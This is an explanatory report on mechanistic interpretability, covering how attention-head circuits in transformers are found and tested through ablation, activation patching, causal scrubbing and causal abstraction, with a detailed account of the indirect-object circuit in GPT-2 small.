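# Circuits of attention heads in transformers, and whether they survive perturbation of their components

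## Attention heads, the residual stream and interventions on them

A circuit is a small set of components in a language model that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as working out which of two people in a sentence received a drink. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. In transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, these components are often attention heads, which read information from earlier positions in a text and add a result to the current one. Researchers establish a circuit largely by removing a head, or replacing its output with the output it produces on a different sentence, and seeing how the model's prediction changes.

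The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and attributed most of the task to 26 of its 144 heads. When they switched off the heads that normally supply the name, other heads that had contributed little began to supply it. The behaviour survived to the extent that the model still produced the right name, but the heads' original roles did not. Whether a description of the circuit survives is a separate question, which depends on whether it correctly predicts what the damaged model does.

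### Tokens, layers and a running sum

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small) that also encodes the token's position. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small. Each of its layers has 12 attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

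Neither the heads nor the MLP overwrite the vector. They compute something from it and add the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At the end of the stack, the stream at any one position is simply

final stream = token embedding + all head outputs + all MLP outputs

give or take some constant terms. A later component can erase what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. *Weight Patching* (2026) extends the same bookkeeping to single MLP neurons, each of which also contributes its own term to the sum.

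Each attention head has its own output, though standard code computes the heads' outputs together. It stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix, the output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of the matrix and adding up the products, so a layer's heads are independent and additive. Researchers label heads by layer and by position within the layer, counting both from zero. Head 9.9, which some papers write as L9H9, is therefore the tenth head of the tenth layer, and GPT-2 small's heads run from 0.0 to 11.11.

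### What one head computes

A head has four learned matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). Let xᵢ be the stream at position i, after a normalisation step that comes up below. For every position j up to and including i, the head computes a score, turns the scores into weights, and writes a weighted sum back to position i:

score: sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ) / √d

weight: aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

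output: hᵢ = O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. The second line is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

The query and key matrices affect only the attention scores, which determine where a head reads. The value and output matrices determine what it writes and have no effect on where it reads. Two heads can therefore put all their attention on "Mary" and have opposite effects, one raising the model's score for that name and the other lowering it. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which the model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with those weights frozen. In an attention-only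 model, ignoring normalisation, the second run is linear. The separation also matters for perturbation, because damage earlier in the model can either shift a head's attention to the wrong word or leave its attention unchanged but corrupt the information it reads there.

Attention weights are easy to plot, and early work on transformers often treated the plots as explanations. Kadem and Zheng (2026) describe how this practice lost credibility in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that deleting highly attended tokens often made little difference. A large weight on a token such as "Mary" therefore shows where a head reads, but only an intervention can establish whether the model's answer depends on that reading.

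### From the stream to an answer

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into next-token probabilities. For a task with a right answer and a natural wrong one, researchers usually track the logit difference, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

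Since the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit difference is a sum too. The following numbers are invented.

| Component | Adds to "Mary" | Adds to "John" | Adds to the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +2.6 | +0.5 | +2.1 |
| Head B | +1.5 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Head C | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Everything else | +4.0 | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| Total | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

A difference of 3.0 makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John". The last column lists direct effects, which are what each component's own output adds to the answer's score without passing through later components. The difference is the more convenient measure because "everything else" mostly favours names in general, as the fourth row shows, and that effect cancels out.

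Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, argue that logit differences also reflect what the components do more closely than probabilities. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name, the wrong answer, by 1 raises the difference by 1 in every sentence. The effect of the same change on probability depends on the starting probability. In their example, adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. But the logit difference doesn't distinguish a rise in the right answer's logit from a fall in the wrong answer's, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

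Normalisation makes this arithmetic slightly inexact. The usual form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a fixed rescaling and shift. A common variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. Only the division causes a problem, because it in effect divides by the size of the stream, which depends on every component. Suppose the size in the example is 10, and head A contributes 21 of a raw total of 30, so that the difference is 3.0. Without head A the raw total is 9. If the size stayed at 10, the difference would be 0.9, but removing such a large contribution probably shrinks the stream, and with a size of 9 the difference is 1.0. Head A's exact direct effect is then 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0, whereas the usual shortcut, which holds the divisor fixed, gives 2.1.

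*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the shortcut with the true effect for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of ordinary text. The shortcut's average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect. The error fell to zero when the model was fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, which confirms that LayerNorm caused it. The error is large, but the figure averages over all heads and concerns the logit of the correct next token, so it does not carry over directly to the difference between the logits of two names. A table of direct effects is still a sensible way to rank heads, but its small entries are not very reliable.

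A head can also affect the logit indirectly, by writing something that later components read. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore compare the direct effect with the total effect, which is the change in the logit when they replace the head's output and let the rest of the model run. The two would be equal if no later component depended on the head and the normalization divisor did not change.

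### Ablation

To ablate a head is to replace its output with an uninformative value. There are three common choices of value.

Zero ablation removes a head's term from the sum that forms the residual stream. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this by multiplying each head's term by a gate, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. A gate that could take other values would make the strength of the perturbation, its dose, adjustable. But zero is an arbitrary setting. Wang and colleagues observe that later components may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also notes that zero is not a neutral value inside the model.

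Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a reference set of texts. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what the ablation removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical template but three unrelated names. If they had averaged over the task's own sentences, which all repeat a name, the average would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which the circuit uses.

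Resampling ablation replaces a head's output with the same head's output on one other prompt. That prompt may be unrelated text, as in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, or a near-copy of the original with a key word changed.

The three methods can give quite different results. For head A in the table, with everything else held fixed, zero ablation reduces the difference from 3.0 to 0.9. If the head adds 0.1 on average over the reference sentences, mean ablation reduces it to 1.0. If the replacement comes from a sentence where the answer is "John" and the head adds −2.0, resampling reduces it to −1.1, and the model now ranks the wrong name higher. The fairest test depends on the claim being tested.

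To ablate a single head, code must zero that head's output before the output projection mixes the heads together. Code that zeroes "head h" in the attention layer's finished output instead removes a slice of every head's contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the two procedures on a copying task and finds that the effects they assign to individual heads are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057) and that their lists of the five most important heads have no head in common. This mistake is easy to make, so readers of an ablation study have reason to check whether the heads were ablated before or after the projection.

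### Activation patching, in two directions

Activation patching generalises resampling. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, and Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean prompt might be the sentence about Mary and John, with the answer "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The first run uses the clean prompt and saves the activations, and the second records what the model does with the corrupted prompt. The third repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation restored from the clean one. Zhang and Nanda express the result as a fraction:

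effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit difference in that run. If the clean run gives 3.0, the corrupted run −3.0 and the patched run 0, the component has recovered half of the behaviour.

Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is needed. When the corrupted activation comes from a corrupted prompt, noising is the same operation as resampling ablation.

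Heimersheim and Nanda stress that corrupting a component in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run are not symmetric tests. Their toy example is a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Corrupting the head's output in a clean run removes the answer, so the head is necessary. Restoring the head's output in a run on random words does not bring the answer back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's clean activation does, because that activation already carries the results of the earlier computation. Restoration therefore shows only that a component is sufficient given the clean computation upstream of it.

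The pattern reverses when two heads are redundant, meaning either can supply the name. Corrupting one changes nothing while the other still works, so noising one head at a time misses both. Denoising finds them, because restoring either head in a corrupted run brings the name back. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing.

Patching in either direction can detect only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" reveals heads that track which name is repeated. It misses heads that track only whether a name is repeated, because both prompts repeat one. Finding those heads requires a corrupted prompt with three different names.

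## What it means for a few heads to implement a computation

Ablation and patching show which heads an answer depends on. A circuit claim usually also describes the computation those heads carry out. The smallest well-understood circuit has two heads and continues repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability of B.

### The induction circuit

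Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no MLPs. For example, a text might mention "Mr. Dursley" and later reach "Mrs. Durs". The tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", so A is "urs" and B is "ley". The circuit then works as follows.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the stream. The first "ley" now carries a mark showing that it follows "urs".
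2. In the second layer, an induction head at the second "urs" compares the current token with the marks at earlier positions. The mark on "ley" matches, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds, which raises the logit of "ley".

When there is no match, the induction head mostly attends to the first token of the text and contributes little.

The weights show how the matching works. Let e(t) be the embedding of token t, and let P be the product of the previous-token head's output and value matrices. Ignoring the other heads and normalisation, the stream at position j after the first layer is

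xⱼ = e(tⱼ) + P e(tⱼ₋₁)

The induction head's attention score from position i to position j then contains, up to the factor 1/√d, the term

e(tᵢ)ᵀ Qᵀ K P e(tⱼ₋₁)

This term compares the current token with the token before position j. If the matrix QᵀKP gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to the token that followed the earlier copy. It then writes OV e(tⱼ), which raises the logit of tⱼ if OV roughly maps each token to itself. Elhage and colleagues checked both conditions through the matrices' eigenvalues, since a positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own score. All the induction heads in their model were at the extreme positive end for both matrices. They treat this as strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some individual tokens.

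*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on which words usually go together.

That definition doesn't specify how the head finds the right position, and Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second method in GPT-2. In this method, the earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies the first A's position instead of its identity. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the result. Both methods give the same answer on a repeated sequence, but the first stores the information it needs at B, while the second stores it at the second A.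 Corrupting what the earlier head writes at B would therefore break only the first method.

### Heads that matter and heads that suffice

The weakest claim about a circuit is that certain heads matter for a behavior. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of this improvement disappeared. They consider the result only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they did not run ablations on their largest models.

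Removing most other heads increased the measure. Olsson and colleagues suggest that removing them damages ordinary prediction, leaving more tokens that copying from the context can help predict. How important a head appears therefore depends partly on the chosen measure.

Attention heads can matter to a computation without being sufficient to perform it. To test whether they are sufficient, a researcher leaves the claimed circuit intact and scrambles the rest of the model's activations. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* generalizes this test. It treats an explanation as a claim about which activations can be resampled without changing the model's behaviour, and tests that claim by resampling them.

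The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the procedure to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. On tokens after which induction tends to help, the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.160. Replacing the outputs of the two induction heads with their outputs on an unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213, so the heads clearly help the model predict what follows these tokens. An explanation of the heads has to account for this increase of 0.053.

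The researchers then restored the induction heads but allowed them only the inputs in the textbook account. Queries and values came from the token embeddings alone, and keys came only from the previous-token head's reading of the previous token. All their other inputs came from the unrelated text. This recovered just 35% of the gap, leaving the loss at about 0.194. The table shows how the percentage rose as the researchers relaxed these restrictions. The first three columns of percentages give the results of restricting one kind of input at a time, and the last gives the results of restricting all three together.

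| Inputs allowed to the induction heads | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Plus the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Plus the last three token positions for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Plus the unrestricted output of four first-layer heads for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
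| As in the third row, but with three first-layer heads treated as always reading the current token for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Much of the missing information came from first-layer heads that attend to the current token or to other copies of it. They change the token's representation in a predictable way before the induction heads read it. The induction heads also seem to match on more than one preceding token. A correction by Elhage and colleagues supports this. After fixing a bug in their code, they found that two of their induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

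The percentage of performance recovered means little unless you know how much the experiment scrambled. An account that allowed every input to matter would explain nothing, yet it would recover 100% because there would be nothing to scramble. The researchers moved from a version that recovered 91% to one that recovered 86% because the second makes a more specific claim about what the first-layer heads do, which makes it a better explanation even though its figure isn't the highest in the table.

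### Matching the steps of an algorithm

The strongest claim is that the circuit's internal states correspond to the variables of a stated algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this idea by describing both the algorithm and the network as causal models, made up of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. The network has far more variables than the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to some part of the network, and if matching interventions on the two always have matching results.

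The standard test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the algorithm on one input, the source, and records the value of an internal variable, then runs it on a second input, the base, with that variable forced to the recorded value. The experimenter does the same with the corresponding part of the network and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. The network half is ordinary activation patching, but the algorithm also predicts the exact answer that the patch should produce.

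For the induction circuit, the variable could be the set of marks that record each token's predecessor. Suppose the base sequence is A B C D A, for which the algorithm gives B, and the source is C E A F A, for which it gives F. The source's fourth position is marked A because its third token is A. If the source's marks replace the base's, the final A in the base matches the fourth position and the algorithm gives D, which neither sequence yields by itself. To test the network, a researcher would record the previous-token head's output at every position of the source and insert it into the base run. If the network's answer also changes from B to D, the head's output behaves as the marks should. A model that used GPT-2's position-copying method would pass this test too. At the final A of the source, its earlier head records that the previous A was in the third position, so the induction head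 reads the fourth position of the base, which again gives D. Leaving the final position unpatched separates the two methods. The answer still changes to D if the model uses the marks, but it stays B if the model copies positions.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests on which the algorithm and the network agree. With n possible inputs, b for the base and s for the source,

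IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s [1 if the outputs agree, 0 if they do not]

An IIA of 1 means agreement on every pair of inputs. Real tasks have too many inputs to test every pair, so researchers test a sample and usually accept a score below 1. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) therefore describes IIA as a graded measure of faithfulness.

The choice of pairs also affects the score. If swapping the variable leaves the algorithm's answer unchanged, swapping a component with no role in the task also changes nothing, which counts as agreement. If 60% of the pairs are like this, an irrelevant component scores at least 0.6. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early study of models that judge how one sentence bears on another, therefore reports success only on pairs where the intervention changes the output. An IIA figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes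 the easy pairs.

### More than one explanation can pass

An explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this in networks small enough for the candidate explanations to be enumerated. These were MLPs without attention heads, trained on logic functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

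A circuit-first search ran each subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that reproduced the full network's answers perfectly. It then listed the ways to read each kept subnetwork's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. An algorithm-first search started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

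In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect subnetworks. Each had 535.8 interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each. In another network, the formula "(A or B) and not (A and B)" fitted perfectly with the step "A or B" located in either of two first-layer neurons. Three other formulas also fitted that network.

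The problem worsened as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, with the median number of explanations rising from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

This problem may carry over to language models. A function of two binary inputs has only four possible inputs, so many descriptions can fit them all, while a language task offers thousands of prompts on which a wrong description might fail. But a language model also contains far more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and still found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few small layers. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. This seems right, especially since competing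 circuits have also been found in language models.

They also suggest that uniqueness may not always matter. Someone who wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that does so reliably. Someone who wants to know how the model actually works needs more than that, and choosing the smallest circuit does not help much, because simplicity failed to single out one explanation in their experiments. Papers on circuits, including the GPT-2 study by Wang and colleagues, tend to write about "the" circuit for a task, although their tests don't show that only one circuit would pass.

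Training networks with random noise on their inputs made the location of the computation less ambiguous but its interpretation more ambiguous. Networks in the basic setup had 52.3 perfect circuits on average, while those trained with noise had 28.6. However, the average number of interpretations per circuit rose from 2,270 to 16,400, and the total number of explanations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. In the algorithm-first search, noise made no significant difference.

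The experiment also doesn't test whether a circuit withstands damage, because the noise was added to the inputs during training rather than to the components of a trained network. The comparison is therefore between networks that learned under different conditions. The baseline is also unclear, because the appendix describes the basic setup as noise-free, whereas the main text says that it included noise.

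### Are heads the right units?

All of this assumes that the parts of a computation line up with the parts of the network. Many researchers doubt that they line up with attention heads, partly because a single head can do several jobs. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copies repeated random tokens and also attends to the matching word in another language when the text contains a translation. Another head that met their definition of an induction head also matched lines of text by their pattern, putting about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. The label "induction head" is accurate for both heads but leaves out much of what they do.

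Conversely, several heads sometimes share one job. In the causal scrubbing experiments, accounting for most of what two induction heads do required several first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues also describe pairs of heads in which one head moves information and a later head moves it again. Such a pair acts as a "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' attention patterns and whose output matrix is the product of their output matrices. These pairs contributed little in the two-layer model they studied, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so they may be more important in larger models.

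Geiger and colleagues state the objection more generally. A concept can be spread over many neurons that also help represent other concepts, so replacing a component's whole activation changes several concepts at once. They instead re-express the activations in coordinates where the concept has its own direction or set of directions, and exchange only the parts of the activations along those directions between the two runs. Other work builds circuits out of features learned by sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.

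Heads have advantages as units of analysis. The architecture defines them, and each has its own attention pattern and adds its own term to the residual stream, so two laboratories that ablate head 9.9 are ablating the same component. A learned direction, by contrast, depends on the method and data that produced it. Finer units can also mislead. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching a direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, which would change the answer as predicted while misrepresenting how the model produces it. Wu and colleagues replied that the resulting explanation still allows prediction and control.

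Head-level circuits are still useful despite this objection, but they support narrower claims. Experiments can test whether head 9.9 copies the name on a given set of prompts, but calling it "a name-copying head" implies that it does nothing else. If the head has two functions, ablating it disrupts both, and part of the damage is unrelated to the circuit under study. If several heads share a function, each head's importance depends on the state of the others, as Kadem and Zheng note.

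### What "survive" can mean

A circuit can survive perturbation in several senses, and different experiments test different ones. The literature has no agreed terms for these senses, so the classification below is this report's own.

| What survives | What changes | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Some components, through ablation, scaling or noise | The model's output stays right, whichever components produce it |
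| The roles | Some components | The same heads go on doing the same jobs |
| The explanation | Some components | The circuit description correctly predicts what the perturbed model does |
| The search result | The sample of prompts or the settings of the search | The search returns the same circuit |
| The circuit, on new prompts | The wording or type of prompt | The same circuit accounts for the behaviour |
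| The circuit, under changed weights | The model, for example through further training | The same heads do the same jobs in the changed model |

Some of the first three can survive an experiment while others do not. Suppose someone ablates the previous-token head in a two-layer model and the model stops predicting "ley" after "Durs". The behaviour has not survived, but the explanation has, because a model that relies on the marks should fail without them. If a backup head instead starts to supply the marks and the prediction stays right, the behaviour survives but the roles have changed. An explanation that included only the original two heads has then failed, because it implied that the prediction would be wrong.

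Repeating a circuit search doesn't test whether a circuit survives perturbation, because the model stays the same. If the results differ, the method may be unreliable, or it may be picking different circuits from a large set of equally good ones, as in the networks whose circuits Méloux and colleagues enumerated. Identical results don't prove that a circuit is unique, because a search that always prefers one kind of circuit will keep returning it even if many others would pass the same tests.

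## Finding a circuit by hand: the indirect-object heads of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small by hand. They started at the model's output and worked backwards, looking at each stage for the earlier heads that supplied information to the ones they had just found. They used interventions to locate heads and identify their roles in the undamaged model. Those roles are the baseline for any later claim that a head still does the same thing after damage.

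### The task and the comparison prompts

In "John gave a drink to Mary", "Mary" is the indirect object, the person who receives something. The indirect object identification task is to supply that name at the end of a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues chose it because it occurs in natural language and a simple rule solves it: collect the names so far, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

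The prompts come from 15 templates. Thirteen describe someone giving an object, and two end in "said to". The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object is a single token, so positions line up across prompts from the same template. Each template comes in two orders, with the recipient named first ("Mary and John … John") or second ("John and Mary … John"). With only one order, a model could succeed by always picking the first name, or always the second.

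For comparison, they used three-name sentences like those in their mean ablations, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which have no single right answer. The measure throughout is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names. GPT-2 small nearly always ranks the right name above the wrong one, but it gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average, because many other words could follow "to".

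### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching is too blunt for tracing a circuit backwards, because replacing a head's output affects everything that reads it. If replacing the output of head 8.6 changes the answer, the head might write to the output itself or might change where a later head attends. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate these possibilities by changing the signal along one connection at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the effect of the connection from component i to component j as

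effect(i → j) = M(normal run) − M(run with the signal from i to j replaced)

where M is the chosen measure, here the logit difference. A positive effect means that the connection helps the model give the right answer.

To find out whether 8.6 influences where head 9.9 attends, a researcher runs the model four times.

1. Run the three-name prompt and save the output of 8.6.
2. Run the original prompt and save the output of every head.
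3. Run the original prompt again with the three-name output of 8.6 in place and every other head held at its saved output. Record the query that 9.9 would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the query of 9.9 to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks any route from 8.6 to 9.9 that passes through another head. The MLPs still recompute their outputs, so a "direct" connection here includes routes through MLPs. This definition is looser than the one used in the earlier table of logit contributions, which counted only a component's own output. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later extended the method to any set of paths through a network, and *APP*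 (2025) lists it among the most widely used techniques for finding circuits.

### Heads that write the name

The search began with each head's connection to the output at the final "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Replacing the signal from head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while replacing the signal from 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

The three helpful heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the recipient's name, and Zhang and Nanda found a similar figure (0.58) on 500 prompts. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. Across 500 prompts, they found that the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also multiplied the residual stream at a name's position, taken after the first MLP, by the head's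 value and output matrices, which simulates a head that attends only to that name. When they converted the result to logits, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This second result is stronger evidence of copying because it depends on the head's weights and not on where the head attends.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names but lower their logits, so Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. When they reversed the sign of these heads' output, the attended name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. They guessed that the heads make the model less confident because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

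McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that head 10.7 has a more general function. When earlier layers predict a word that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues removed everything from the head except this mechanism and found that, on ordinary web text, it accounted for 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

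This finding also moves the negative heads to a place after the name movers in the circuit. The negative heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers have already written "Mary" into the stream. Head 10.7 can respond only to 9.6 and 9.9, because 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.7, and heads in a layer all read the stream before any of them writes to it.

### Heads that steer the name movers

Name movers would copy "John" just as readily as "Mary", so something must direct their attention to "Mary". An earlier head could influence a name mover through its values, keys or queries. The values seemed only to copy the name. The keys at "Mary" were unlikely to help much, because "Mary" comes before the second "John" and a position can't attend to later ones. That left the queries at the final "to" as the likely route.

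Path patching into those queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four connections at once moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues called the four heads S-inhibition heads, because they reduce attention to the subject of the sentence's last clause. These heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention from the final "to" on the second "John".

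Zhang and Nanda provide separate evidence that the four heads are a bottleneck. They changed the second "John" in the prompts to "Mary", then restored only the S-inhibition heads' activations from the original run. This recovered 104% of the lost logit difference.

The S-inhibition heads might steer attention away from the name "John" (a token signal) or from a particular place in the sentence (a position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two by replacing the four heads' activations with activations from altered prompts. Swapping the first two names inverts the position signal but keeps "John" as the repeated name. Substituting random names in the same pattern keeps the position signal but makes the token signal irrelevant. Making Mary the giver inverts both signals. Combinations of these changes gave the following logit differences.

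| | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original token signal | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random token signal | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted token signal | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted token signal. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name itself. Wang and colleagues put the average error at 7% of the normal logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average, which suggests that a small part of the preference for the right name depends on neither signal.

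It is less clear what the position signal encodes. It does not encode absolute position, because a longer opening to the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 instead of 3.56). Wang and colleagues expected it to encode mainly the relative position of the two mentions of "John". In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) broke the outputs of attention layers into learned features and instead interpreted the signal as encoding whether the repeated name came before or after "and". A longer opening changes neither property, so the earlier test could not distinguish between the two explanations. If Kissane and colleagues are right, the mechanism depends more on the wording of the templates than the label "position signal" implies.

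### Heads that detect the repetition

The S-inhibition heads carry information about the first "John" but attend mainly to the second, so earlier heads must have brought that information there. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads, all active at the second "John".

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". Wang and colleagues named them duplicate-token heads and proposed that they copy the earlier name's position. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend instead to "went", the word after the first "John", as induction heads would. An induction head needs a previous-token head to mark "went" as following "John", so the researchers looked for heads that affect the induction heads' keys at "went". They found 2.2 and 4.11, which both attend mainly to the previous token. They also looked for heads that affect the induction heads' queries, but found none with a significant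 effect. This circuit therefore appears to use the marks described in the two-layer model rather than the position-copying method that Olsson and colleagues also reported in GPT-2.

Wang and colleagues tested these labels outside the task by giving the model 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token scores of all 144 heads. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction attention and the top 20 for raising the logit of the correct next token. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attention to an earlier copy of the current token.

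Later heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", whereas induction heads at the second "John" would normally promote "went" as the next word. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the duplicate-token and induction heads supply this position signal, but did not work out how the heads encode it. When they gave these heads activations from prompts with an altered position signal, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% as large as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Activations from prompts with a different repeated name in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop. The token signal must therefore come from elsewhere, most likely from the second "John" itself, whose identity is already in the stream at the position the S-inhibition heads read.

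A separate search of the S-inhibition heads' keys, which help determine where those heads attend, found three weaker members of these classes. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 behave roughly like induction heads, and 0.10 roughly like a duplicate-token head, but they spread their attention widely. Head 5.8, for example, gives "went" less than 0.1 of its attention. Wang and colleagues called them "fuzzy" heads and suggested that they amplify the position signal. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also act through these keys, but there they work against the right answer.

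### One prompt through the circuit

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defines each class of head by the position where it is active and the position it attends to. The table shows these positions for each class in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", in the order the model computes the answer.

| Class and heads | Active at | Attends to | Contribution |
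|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | Records that "John" is a repeat, and where the earlier copy is |
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | Marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Induction: 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | Finds the mark and adds to the record of where the first "John" is |
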